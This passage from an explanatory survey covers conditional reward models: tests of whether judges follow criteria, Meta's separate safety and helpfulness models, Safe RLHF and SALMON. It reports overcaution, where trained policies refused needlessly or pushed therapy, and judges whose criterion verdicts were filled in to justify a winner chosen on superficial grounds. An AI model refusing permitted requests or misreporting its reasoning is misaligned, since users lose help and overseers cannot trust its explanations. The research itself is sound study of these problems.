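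*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives judge models an optional written guide to evaluation, called a skill. The researchers took cases from five parts of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark InternLM used, and reserved 100 from each part as an "evolving set", leaving 1,263 for testing. Skills have room to help, since without one a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the best of four responses in 55.8% of cases on average, and in only 26.7% of those about following precise instructions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But if the skills are developed on cases from the same benchmark, a higher score would show that the guide suits that benchmark. That is easier to achieve than following a rule a new user has just written.

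## Do reward models obey the condition they are given?

A reward model can do well on a test that includes written conditions while barely using the conditions. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, was trained on 300,000 examples, each with a criterion. On Preference Bench, where every pair of responses also has a criterion, it picked the right response 95.1% of the time. When Pitis and colleagues removed the criteria, it still scored 95.0%.

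In most such pairs, one response is better by any reasonable standard. If the condition changes the right answer in only 10 pairs out of 100, a model that judges general quality perfectly but ignores the condition scores 90%. A better measure is steerability, or how far a reward model's ranking changes correctly when its condition changes. To measure it, a tester keeps the query and responses fixed, swaps the condition, and checks whether the ranking swaps too.

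### Pairs with two opposite labels

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose called RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"). Each item has one query, two responses and two conditions, and each condition favours a different response.

One query is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A mentions vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, while Response B discusses sales and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is verified nutritional facts and historical data, and B should win if it is the economic impact on the food industry. Each response is only one paragraph announcing what the essay will cover, so a judge has little reason to choose between them on general quality.

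A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario about a student, and the reward model has to infer which features matter to that student. In one scenario, the student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class; in the other, the student is preparing for a business studies competition. The scenarios were not supposed to state the criterion, but the nutrition one comes close because it mentions nutritional information and historical context.

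GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of this material. It proposed two criteria for each of about 42,000 queries with no single correct answer, avoiding direct opposites such as brevity and detail. It then wrote two responses to each query that reasonable people would both call good, and rejected weak items in a separate pass. The final dataset has 10,167 training items and 1,000 test items, with no shared queries. The researchers checked 100 items from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. They acknowledge that filtering out unclear items made the test rather easy.

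A model whose ranking never changes is right under exactly one of the two conditions, so it can expect to score 50% however good its general judgement. The results, from models that newer ones have since replaced, show this clearly:

| Model | No condition (%) | Criterion (%) | Scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
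| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

Prometheus 2, which had scored 95% on Preference Bench, came last in both conditioned columns.

An accuracy of 90% sounds better here than it is, because a model that ignores the condition already gets half. Suppose a model either ranks a pair correctly under both conditions or keeps the same ranking under both. If s is the share of pairs on which its ranking stays put, its accuracy a is

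$$a = (1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 2(1-a)$$

Under this assumption, GPT-4 Turbo's ranking did not change on about 20% of the pairs with criteria and half of the pairs with scenarios. The fine-tuned model's ranking did not change on 3% and about 8% of them, respectively.

Random tie-breaking also caused some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. It rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and when two responses got the same rating, the researchers picked one at random. They calculated finer scores for the Llama models from the probability of each possible rating, but these probabilities were not available for GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison therefore understates how well GPT-4 Turbo could have done with a finer scale.

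### What the fine-tuned model learned

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model for one pass over about 34,000 examples, which took about eight hours on a single A100 processor. Roughly 20,000 examples came from RPR, half with criteria and half with scenarios. The other 13,333 came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with a vague condition such as "Overall quality" or "N/A" attached. These examples trained the model to judge general quality when the condition is not specific.

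The fine-tuned model scores best on test items produced by the same GPT-4 Turbo process as its training data. A harder test uses system prompts from Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset in which several system prompts accompany the same query. Pitis and colleagues paired responses to the same query and treated the system prompt as the condition. This setup is closer to InternLM2's design than a one-sentence criterion is. The model's accuracy fell to 78.7%, still well above its base model (67.9%) and GPT-4 Turbo (64.0%). Some of the errors may come from the dataset, because its creators did not design the responses so that preferences between them would reverse under different system prompts.

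The researchers also varied the training data, which gives the best evidence about why the fine-tuning worked. They trained one version of the model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training set that goes with Preference Bench. Every example has a criterion, but the response that better meets it is usually also the better response overall. On the system-prompt test, this version scored 64.1%, below the base model without extra training. Including conditions in the training data does not seem to be enough if the model can predict the labels without reading the conditions. This is also a concern for InternLM2, whose training data may always have paired each type of query with the same prompt.

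The result holds for more than one base model. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the same data raised its accuracy with criteria from 76.1% to 96.8% and its accuracy with system prompts from 59.7% to 68.1%.

Another experiment tested whether a single condition could serve many queries. GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the 1,000 test items in the role of five invented users, each described by a paragraph about their tastes. With the matching description as its condition, the fine-tuned model agreed with these labels 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% without one. One user, who liked stories and metaphors, mostly disagreed with the model's default preferences, and adding the description raised agreement from 31.3% to 81.5%.

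GPT-4 Turbo could also write the description from examples of a user's choices. Average agreement was 63.7% with a description based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. A developer who cannot put a standard into words can get a usable condition this way with little effort, though the labels here came from a model playing a role, not from people.

### Asking for bad answers

The responses in an RPR pair are close in general quality, so the model has only a weak default preference for the condition to override. Pitis and colleagues made the test harder by attaching two adversarial conditions to pairs in which people clearly preferred one response. The "nonsense" condition calls for responses that make no sense and for random ratings, so a model that follows it should agree with the original labels 50% of the time. The "negative" condition calls for bad examples and for higher ratings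 for poor responses, so agreement should be as low as possible.

The table gives agreement with people's choices on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models' replies.

| Model | No condition (%) | Nonsense (%) | Negative (%) | Rankings reversed by the negative condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 10 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 70.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 21 |
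| Mistral reward model (7B) | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 23 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 77.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 47 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 77 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 74 |

The last column is an estimate that does not appear in the paper. No model could reach 0% in the negative test, because none agrees perfectly with people's choices to begin with. If a model's normal accuracy is a and it reverses a share f of its rankings, spread evenly over right and wrong ones, its new accuracy is

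$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{a-a'}{2a-1}$$

UltraRM scored 71.9%, whereas reversing every ranking would have given 22.9%. Its score is consistent with the instruction having reversed about one ranking in ten. The same model scored 87.6% on RPR with criteria, so it can apply a condition when two responses are about equally good. It mostly keeps its usual ranking when the condition favours something it has learned to penalise.

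Fine-tuning on RPR helped, but the model still reversed only about half of its rankings. Its training included no examples of this kind, since every RPR criterion had to be one a reasonable person might adopt and both responses had to be good. The model did better on Preference Bench, where its agreement under the negative condition (lower is better) was 29.3%, compared with 50.5% for its base model and 71.1% for Prometheus 2.

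The nonsense results are harder to interpret. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 Instruct scored 28.9%, far below the ideal of 50%. It may have preferred the worse response because it followed the first half of the condition, which asks for responses that make no sense. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.3%, close to the ideal, but it would also score about 50% if it gave every response the same rating, because ties were settled at random.

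No developer wants a chat model that gives bad answers, so the negative condition is useful mainly as an extreme case. More ordinary conditions can also conflict with a reward model's defaults. A pharmacy that wants its assistant to decline all dosage questions needs the reward model to prefer reply A, which a model trained mostly on helpfulness will usually score lower.

### Adding conditions to ordinary tests

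Most existing benchmarks have no written conditions. Pitis and colleagues added one to each part of HHH, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and RewardBench, the benchmark on which InternLM reported its results. Each condition was like the system prompt a developer might write for that kind of task. For example, the condition for programming questions in RewardBench specified working code without bugs.

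| Model | HHH, without and with conditions (%) | RewardBench, without and with conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 89.1 → 90.5 | 81.8 → 83.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 88.7 → 91.9 | 83.8 → 87.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.1 → 87.3 | 82.4 → 82.1 |

HHH has only about 220 pairs, so the fine-tuned model's gain of 3.2 points amounts to about seven pairs and could be chance. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the gain of 3.3 points there is much less likely to be chance. The base model gained only 1.5 points from the same conditions.

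The RewardBench conditions, however, described the desired kind of response as well as the task. For dangerous requests, the condition specified a refusal to respond dangerously, while for harmless requests that only sound dangerous, it specified a helpful and detailed response. Whoever wrote the conditions knew which kind each request was, so the conditions helped the reward model make the judgement the test is meant to measure. A deployed system would need a router to make that distinction, and each routing mistake would reduce the gain.

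In a test on Chatbot Arena pairs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy depended on how the condition was chosen. When GPT-4 Turbo guessed a suitable criterion from the query and the two responses, accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 Turbo could also see which response the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%, but this figure is inflated because a criterion written with that knowledge can reveal that choice. The small gain without that knowledge is consistent with the bound described earlier, in which a badly chosen condition adds error even when the reward model judges well.

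### Newer reversal tests

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 tested whether a reward model's judgements change with the condition. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) measures how far reward models can be steered towards a user's values and style preferences.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is the best human-labelled test, although it tests judges that read images as well as text. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses under one criterion at a time, with three of them labelling each pair. The criteria included completeness, creativity and freedom from factual errors for open-ended tasks such as describing a picture, and logic and conciseness for reasoning tasks. Of the 425 queries, 315 had at least two criteria that favoured different responses, giving 782 conflicts.

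The test's strictest measure counts a query as correct only if the judge picks the right response under every criterion. The strongest proprietary models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this for 32.8% of open-ended queries and 53.2% of reasoning queries. Each query has a little over three criteria, so if errors are independent, the models got about 72% and 83% of individual judgements right.

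A judge that ignored the criteria and always preferred one response to the other could be fully correct only where the criteria all agree. That is true of 31% of the open-ended queries and 13% of the reasoning ones. The best open-ended result is therefore barely above the most that a judge could score without using the criteria at all, while the reasoning result is far above it. (A judge that ignored the criteria would be unlikely to reach that maximum, so the open-ended score does not mean that the best judges ignored them.)

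Xiong and colleagues selected difficult pairs by removing those on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality. The scores would probably be higher on everyday material. The models are also from 2025, so the scores may become outdated sooner than the paper's finding about fine-tuning. Judges fine-tuned on a single overall preference per pair got better at checking responses against the image, but not at following separate criteria. This fits the evidence from RPR that a model needs training data in which the criterion determines the answer.

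Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used a language model to reverse each of the clinician-written criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, leaving the responses unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged whether each response passed. Its verdict flipped as expected in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama.

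The details suggest explanations for these figures other than near-total disregard for the criterion. For Gemma's responses, the judge gave a fail under both the original and the reversed criterion in 82.4% of cases, and a pass under both in only 0.8%, so it may have been inclined to fail almost everything. Some of the double failures could also be correct. For example, if a criterion asks for a warning about side effects and its reversed version asks for a claim that there are none, a response that never mentions side effects fails both.

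The judge also did poorly when the response changed and the criterion stayed the same. When one response was written to meet a criterion and another to break it, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%. A judge that often can't tell whether a response meets a criterion will do badly at reversal tests, however closely it attends to the text. Bagaria and colleagues deny that limited model capacity is the cause, but they tested only one small judge, so their results can't rule it out.

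A condition can also be a set of example preferences, some of which a tester can reverse. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained reward models to read up to 16 example preferences before scoring a new pair, then flipped the labels in a chosen share of the examples. If 30% of the labels are flipped, a well-calibrated model should predict the original preference about 70% of the time. On pairs about moral dilemmas, their model tracked the share of flipped examples more closely than a judge that writes out its verdicts did.

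The training makes confidence depend on the number of examples. For each pair, the model predicts both the probability that one response is better and how certain it is of that probability. Under one of the settings tested, the loss for a pair with N examples is lowest at a probability of

$$\mu^* = \frac{N+1}{N+2}$$

which is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after 16. More examples also raised the model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%. This second result is weaker evidence of steerability, because RM-Bench rewards correct answers, and the examples may have helped the model to judge correctness without making it any more willing to change its mind.

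### Verdicts that follow the winner

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a judge writes out its reasoning, its verdicts on individual criteria can be unreliable even when its final choice is right. Reading those verdicts seems a simpler way to check a judge, but a developer can't rely on it alone.

Their judge writes its own criteria for each query, marks which response each criterion favours, and then picks a winner. If training rewards only the right winner, the judge can choose on superficial grounds such as length, fill in verdicts on the criteria to support that choice, and still receive the full reward when the choice is right. To check for this, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts on the criteria with evaluations that a language model had extracted from people's written comments.

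| Training | Final choice correct (%) | Verdicts on single criteria correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the final choice | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with the full method | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the final choice made that choice more accurate but made the separate verdicts less accurate. A developer who tracked only the final choice would have seen steady progress and missed the decline in the verdicts.

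The remedy relies on a second model, called a single-criterion probe. It reads the query, the two responses and one criterion, and says which response the criterion favours or declares a tie. It never sees the other criteria or the judge's final choice, so it has no winner to defend. Chen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples and then froze it. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns extra reward for agreeing with the probe:

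$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\text{criteria on which the judge and the probe agree}}{\text{all criteria the judge wrote}}$$

Suppose the judge writes four criteria and marks reply B as better on all of them. If the probe favours B on two, A on one and neither on the last, the judge earns a reward of 0.5. It can raise this reward by marking A as better on the criterion where the probe favours A, and it can still pick B overall.

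The full method also guides the judge towards better criteria. Without the probe's reward, this guidance left the accuracy of single verdicts at 56.5%, so the probe accounts for most of the improvement. Training the probe for the task mattered more than its size. The judge scored slightly higher on standard benchmarks with a trained 4-billion-parameter probe than with an untrained 32-billion-parameter one. The finished judge still got about a third of its verdicts on single criteria wrong.

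This judge writes its own criteria, so the experiment does not test whether a reward model obeys a condition that a developer supplies. It does suggest caution about treating a reward model's explanation as proof that it followed such a condition. The same caution applies to the model in *RewardAnything*, although the correct ranking there depends on the principles, so it is harder for the model to choose a ranking first and justify it afterwards.

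Details that should not matter can also affect a judge's verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the description of each level, so that 1 meant excellent where 5 had before. Once the scores were converted back, a judge that followed the descriptions should have given the same ratings as before, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement never improved, and GPT-4o mini showed the largest drop on three benchmarks. Judges seem to associate high numbers with good answers, which competes with the written definition much as a preference for good answers competed with the negative condition.

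*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same response can also change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. A developer who adds "be concise" to a list of safety rules may therefore change how the judge applies those rules. Scoring each criterion in a separate run avoids this, but ten criteria then require ten runs per response.

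## Can one conditioned model replace separate helpfulness and safety models?

For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), argues that this makes the task easier, because a single reward model would have to both recognise the better response and work out whether the query was an attempt to provoke harm.

Meta also kept the labels separate. Annotators wrote a query and compared two responses under either the helpfulness guidelines or the safety guidelines. For safety, they wrote queries meant to provoke bad behaviour and recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe.

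### Each model on the other's data

Meta tested both models on both kinds of pairs. "Clear" pairs are those in which the annotator rated one response significantly better.

| Test pairs | Safety model (% correct) | Helpfulness model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, clear | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, clear | 64.6 | 80.7 |

Each model did better on its own kind of data. The helpfulness model trailed the safety model by only 1.7 points on safety pairs, while the safety model trailed by 7 points on helpfulness pairs. The gap on clear safety pairs is more serious, because the helpfulness model got 10.1% of them wrong, compared with 5.7% for the safety model.

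The training data probably explains much of this pattern. Meta included some of its safety data when it trained the helpfulness model. Only 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness pairs, which Meta included because they improved accuracy when both responses were safe. The helpfulness model is therefore close to a pooled, unconditioned reward model, and it nearly matched the safety model on safety. Meta didn't report results for one model trained on all the data, so we can't tell how much accuracy a single model would have lost.

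### Meta's rule for combining the scores

With two scores for every response, Meta needed a rule to turn them into one reward. It tagged the queries in its training set that might draw out unsafe responses, then used

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Before PPO, the training program applies the logit function, ln(R/(1−R)), which spreads out scores near the two ends, and then rescales the results to a standard mean and spread.

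The rule picks one score instead of averaging the two. Meta published two examples on which its models disagreed, and they show how much the chosen score depends on the tag. The last two columns show the rule applied to Meta's scores.

| Query and response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if tagged | Reward if not tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Ponzi schemes work and how people set them up; a full explanation | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
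| How to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run; a refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Meta's tags serve the same purpose as routing in a conditional reward model, so using separate models doesn't remove the need to decide which standard applies to a query. Meta's rule also includes a threshold, which can catch a dangerous response even when nobody tagged the query.

On Meta's safety test set, only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below the 0.15 threshold. Of all the responses that scored below it, 89% were unsafe. If the query has no tag, the unsafe responses that the threshold misses are rewarded for helpfulness alone, like the Ponzi explanation. A higher threshold would miss fewer unsafe responses, but it would also penalise more safe ones.

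### Safety as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to be as helpful as possible while staying within a safety limit. Annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives more harmful responses a higher score, c.

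Ordinary preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so it can't say where "unsafe" begins. The cost model's loss adds two terms that use the safety labels:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term ranks the pair, and the other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. For a harmful response, the corresponding term adds 0.13 to the loss if the cost is 2 and 2.13 if it is −2.

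Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was −3 in the second and third rounds of training. The policy could meet that limit and still give a seriously harmful answer one time in ten, since nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5.

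To enforce the limit, the training program in effect rewards each response with

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$$

The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above the limit, so safety counts for more, and falls when the policy is comfortably within the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. At the settings for the later rounds, if λ is 1 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, one update raises λ to about 1.08.

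The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. As judged by GPT-4, very low and very high values improved one objective but worsened the other, and moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than a changing λ did. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test queries fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Based on human judges' ratings, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The original was Alpaca-7B, a weak model even in 2023, so it had plenty of room to improve.

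Dai and colleagues also tested asking annotators for a single overall preference. Two annotators then agreed 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone. A chat model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under the full method.

This is good evidence for separate labels but weaker evidence for separate models, because a conditional reward model can learn from the same separate labels, with a condition attached to each. The comparison also replaced the separate labels, the two models and the changing weight all at once, so it can't show which of the three mattered most.

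### What a separate safety score allows

A developer with a separate safety score can set a minimum for it. Under Meta's rule, a response that scores below 0.15 for safety gets a low reward however helpful it is. With a single pooled score, enough helpfulness can outweigh a safety problem without the developer being able to see it. Harmful responses are still possible under both Meta's threshold and the limit in *Safe RLHF*, because both work by changing the reward and depend on models that make mistakes. In the second and third rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model was wrong about whether a response was safe or harmful about 15% of the time.

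Separate scores also make problems easier to find. *Llama 2* compares versions of its chat model trained with different amounts of safety data. One query asks the model to play a woman with strong views on pizza, who calls pineapple topping an abomination, and then invites her out for a slice. The version trained with no safety data accepts in character, and its reply scores 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The version trained with all the safety data declines and objects to the word "abomination", scoring 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The refusal is only slightly safer and loses nearly all the helpfulness, but a single combined score would have shown only a decline.

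Separate models can also be retrained separately. If a new kind of jailbreak fools the safety model, the developer can retrain that model without changing any helpfulness scores. In a conditional reward model, all the conditions share one set of weights, so retraining under the safety condition may change the scores under the others, and the developer would have to test every condition again.

Only the last of these three advantages requires separate weights. A developer can get the other two, the floor and the audit, from a conditional model by scoring each response twice, once under each condition.

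### The case for one model

A single conditioned model takes less memory than two separate models, which is one reason InternLM2 used conditioning. The difference is larger with a method like *Safe RLHF*, which estimates future reward and future cost separately and so normally needs a second critic as well.

Another argument is that judging safety and judging helpfulness draw on much of the same knowledge. Judging whether an answer to a chemistry question is useful requires understanding the question, and so does judging whether the answer is dangerous. Meta's finding that some helpfulness data improved its safety model supports this, but the benefit came from mixing the training data, and Meta still had two models.

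With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to choose a threshold or a weight for merging scores, though somebody still has to choose the condition.

A large enough reward model may not need a condition. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's reward models on mixtures of about 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and the larger ones, up to 52 billion parameters, were more accurate and much less sensitive to the proportions.

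Bai and colleagues suggest that these models first identify the kind of query and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Meta feared that a single model would lack this skill. However, choosing the right standard was fairly easy in this experiment because the wording of a query usually indicated which one applied, as in the original jailbreak data described earlier.

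The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also seems unusual. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, the model judged summaries well and did no worse on helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers may therefore have little to worry about when combining skills other than safety in one reward model.

Even a reward model that ranks both kinds of data well can produce a chat model that favors one objective over the other. At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Declining to answer is easy to learn and scores very well on hostile queries, while being helpful is harder, so training had pushed the policies too far toward harmlessness and not far enough toward helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found this by plotting the scores for the two kinds of queries separately,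 without a second reward model. They partly fixed it by using more helpfulness queries in reinforcement learning.

They traced part of the problem to the labels. In the harmlessness task, workers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data had many examples of what to avoid but few of good replies to harmful requests. A separate safety model trained on those labels would have had the same gap.

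### One model against Llama 2's two

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Sun and colleagues tested SALMON's reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and reported the results alongside those of Llama 2's separate helpfulness and safety models. They kept the weights of SALMON's model fixed and changed only the principles. SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant are older public reward models.

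| Judge | Helpfulness pairs (%) | Harmlessness pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 66.8 | 34.2 |
| Open Assistant | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2, safety model | 55.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2, helpfulness model | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| SALMON, ordinary reward model without principles | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| SALMON, safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 |
| SALMON, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| SALMON, prohibition on self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 |
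| SALMON's chat model, asked which reply is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| SALMON's chat model, asked which reply is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 |

SALMON's single reward model matched Llama 2's separate helpfulness and safety models on helpfulness but scored 3.5 points lower on safety. With the right principles for each test, it scored 72.1% on helpfulness and 71.2% on safety, compared with 72.0% for Llama 2's helpfulness model and 74.7% for its safety model.

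The comparison is rough, partly because Sun and colleagues copied the Llama 2 figures from Meta's paper instead of running the models. They trained their own model on 160,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs, from the same collection as the test pairs. Meta also trained its safety model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which may account for some of that model's lead.

Before it learned to follow principles, SALMON's reward model already scored 71.8% and 70.3%. With the right principles, it scored only 0.3 and 0.9 points higher, which could easily be chance. Most of the single model's performance here therefore came from ordinary training on mixed data, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

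The wrong principles cut accuracy by 12.9 points on helpfulness pairs and 7.1 on harmlessness pairs, compared with the right ones. A router choosing between the two sets of principles would have to be right about 98% of the time on helpfulness pairs and 87% on harmlessness pairs to match the model without principles. Llama 2's models have a similar weakness. Sending a helpfulness pair to the safety model lowers accuracy by 16.6 points, though sending a harmlessness pair to the helpfulness model lowers it by only 3.7.

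### Changing the principles during training

Sun and colleagues also tested whether different principles lead to different chat models. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model three times, for 20 to 50 PPO steps, once each with principles about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They then tested the three models on HHH, the small benchmark described earlier, where the models chose between two given answers rather than writing their own.

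| Questions about | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Honesty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Each set of principles raised its target score, and the helpful and harmless sets each lowered the other's score. But the benchmark has only about 220 questions in four groups, so one question changes a group's score by roughly 2 points, and each intended gain amounts to one or two questions. The largest change was an unintended fall of 11 points in the "other" group.

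On harmlessness, the model trained with harmless principles still scored below Llama 2's chat model, which scored 0.95. Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from Meta's extra safety training or from their own training queries, which were drawn from ordinary conversations and included few hostile ones. If the second explanation is right, a safety condition won't have much effect unless training includes enough hostile queries, because the policy learns only from the queries it answers.

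They also tried to reduce false refusals, in which a chat model turns down a harmless request, by removing the safety principles and training Llama 2's chat model for another 100 steps. They describe the approach as effective, but the result they give is a tiny rise in MT-Bench score, from 6.88 to 6.95, and MT-Bench doesn't measure refusals. They do not report whether the model also became more willing to answer dangerous requests.

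In one hand-picked example, the reward model chose from 64 draft replies to a request for a hacking forum on the dark web. With the helpfulness principles, it selected a reply that declined but recommended lawful places to study computer security, while with the safety principles it selected a shorter refusal that told the user to look for reputable sources.

### The painkiller question in both designs

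Suppose that, besides reply A (the refusal) and reply B (the dose with a warning), the policy writes a reply D, which gives the dose and explains how to get round the limit on how many packets a pharmacy will sell. Many people would find D the most useful of the three, and for someone in danger it is the worst. To compare the designs fairly, suppose that both give the same scores. (The numbers are invented.)

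| Design | Reply A | Reply B | Reply D | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, query tagged as risky | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | A |
| Two models, query not tagged | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | B |
| One model, safety condition | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | A |
| One model, usefulness condition | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | D |

The two designs disagree only when nobody has recognised the query as risky. Meta's rule still checks the safety score of each response, and because D's is below 0.15, D gets a reward of 0.05. With the conditional model, the safety decision is the choice of condition, which comes before the model reads any response. Under the usefulness condition, D earns the highest reward.

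In *Safe RLHF*, the choice between A and B depends on λ, the weight on cost. Suppose A has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −3, while B has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −1. A scores 0.5 + 3λ and B scores 1.5 + λ, so B scores higher only when λ is below 0.5. λ depends on the average cost across all the training queries. If the policy has been giving dangerous answers about weapons, λ rises, and the painkiller question becomes more likely to get a refusal.

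A developer can give the conditional model the same protection as Meta's separate models by scoring each response under both conditions and applying Meta's rule. This keeps the saving in memory but gives up some of the saving in computation. The second score takes little extra computation in SALMON's layout, where the principles come last. The developer would also need responses labelled safe or unsafe to set the threshold, as Meta did. However, because both scores come from the same weights, a response that exploits a quirk in the model may score too high under both conditions. Two models trained on different data are less likely to share the quirk.

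### Recent choices

Research on safe training has continued to separate reward from cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also read images, and still alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the chat model's weights and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. It also describes several attempts to improve on the limit on average cost in *Safe RLHF*. One replaces that limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another constrains the whole distribution of costs, which could prevent nine very safe answers from offsetting a dangerous one.

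These are research methods, and companies may do something different. Two developers' accounts from 2025, both mentioned earlier, give only hints about company practice. OpenAI combined several reward signals when it trained the flattering GPT-4o update, but its account does not concern a split between helpfulness and safety. The written criteria in *Every Activation Boosted* are closer to conditioning. Neither account compares its approach with the alternative, so they don't show which works better for safety.

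## How well can a condition control style?

A helpful, safe reply can still be unpleasant to read. Style here means a reply's length, reading difficulty, confidence, warmth and formatting (such as bold text or bullet points). A writer can change most of these without changing what the reply recommends. Reply B, which gives the painkiller dose with a warning, could be one blunt sentence or four friendly paragraphs.

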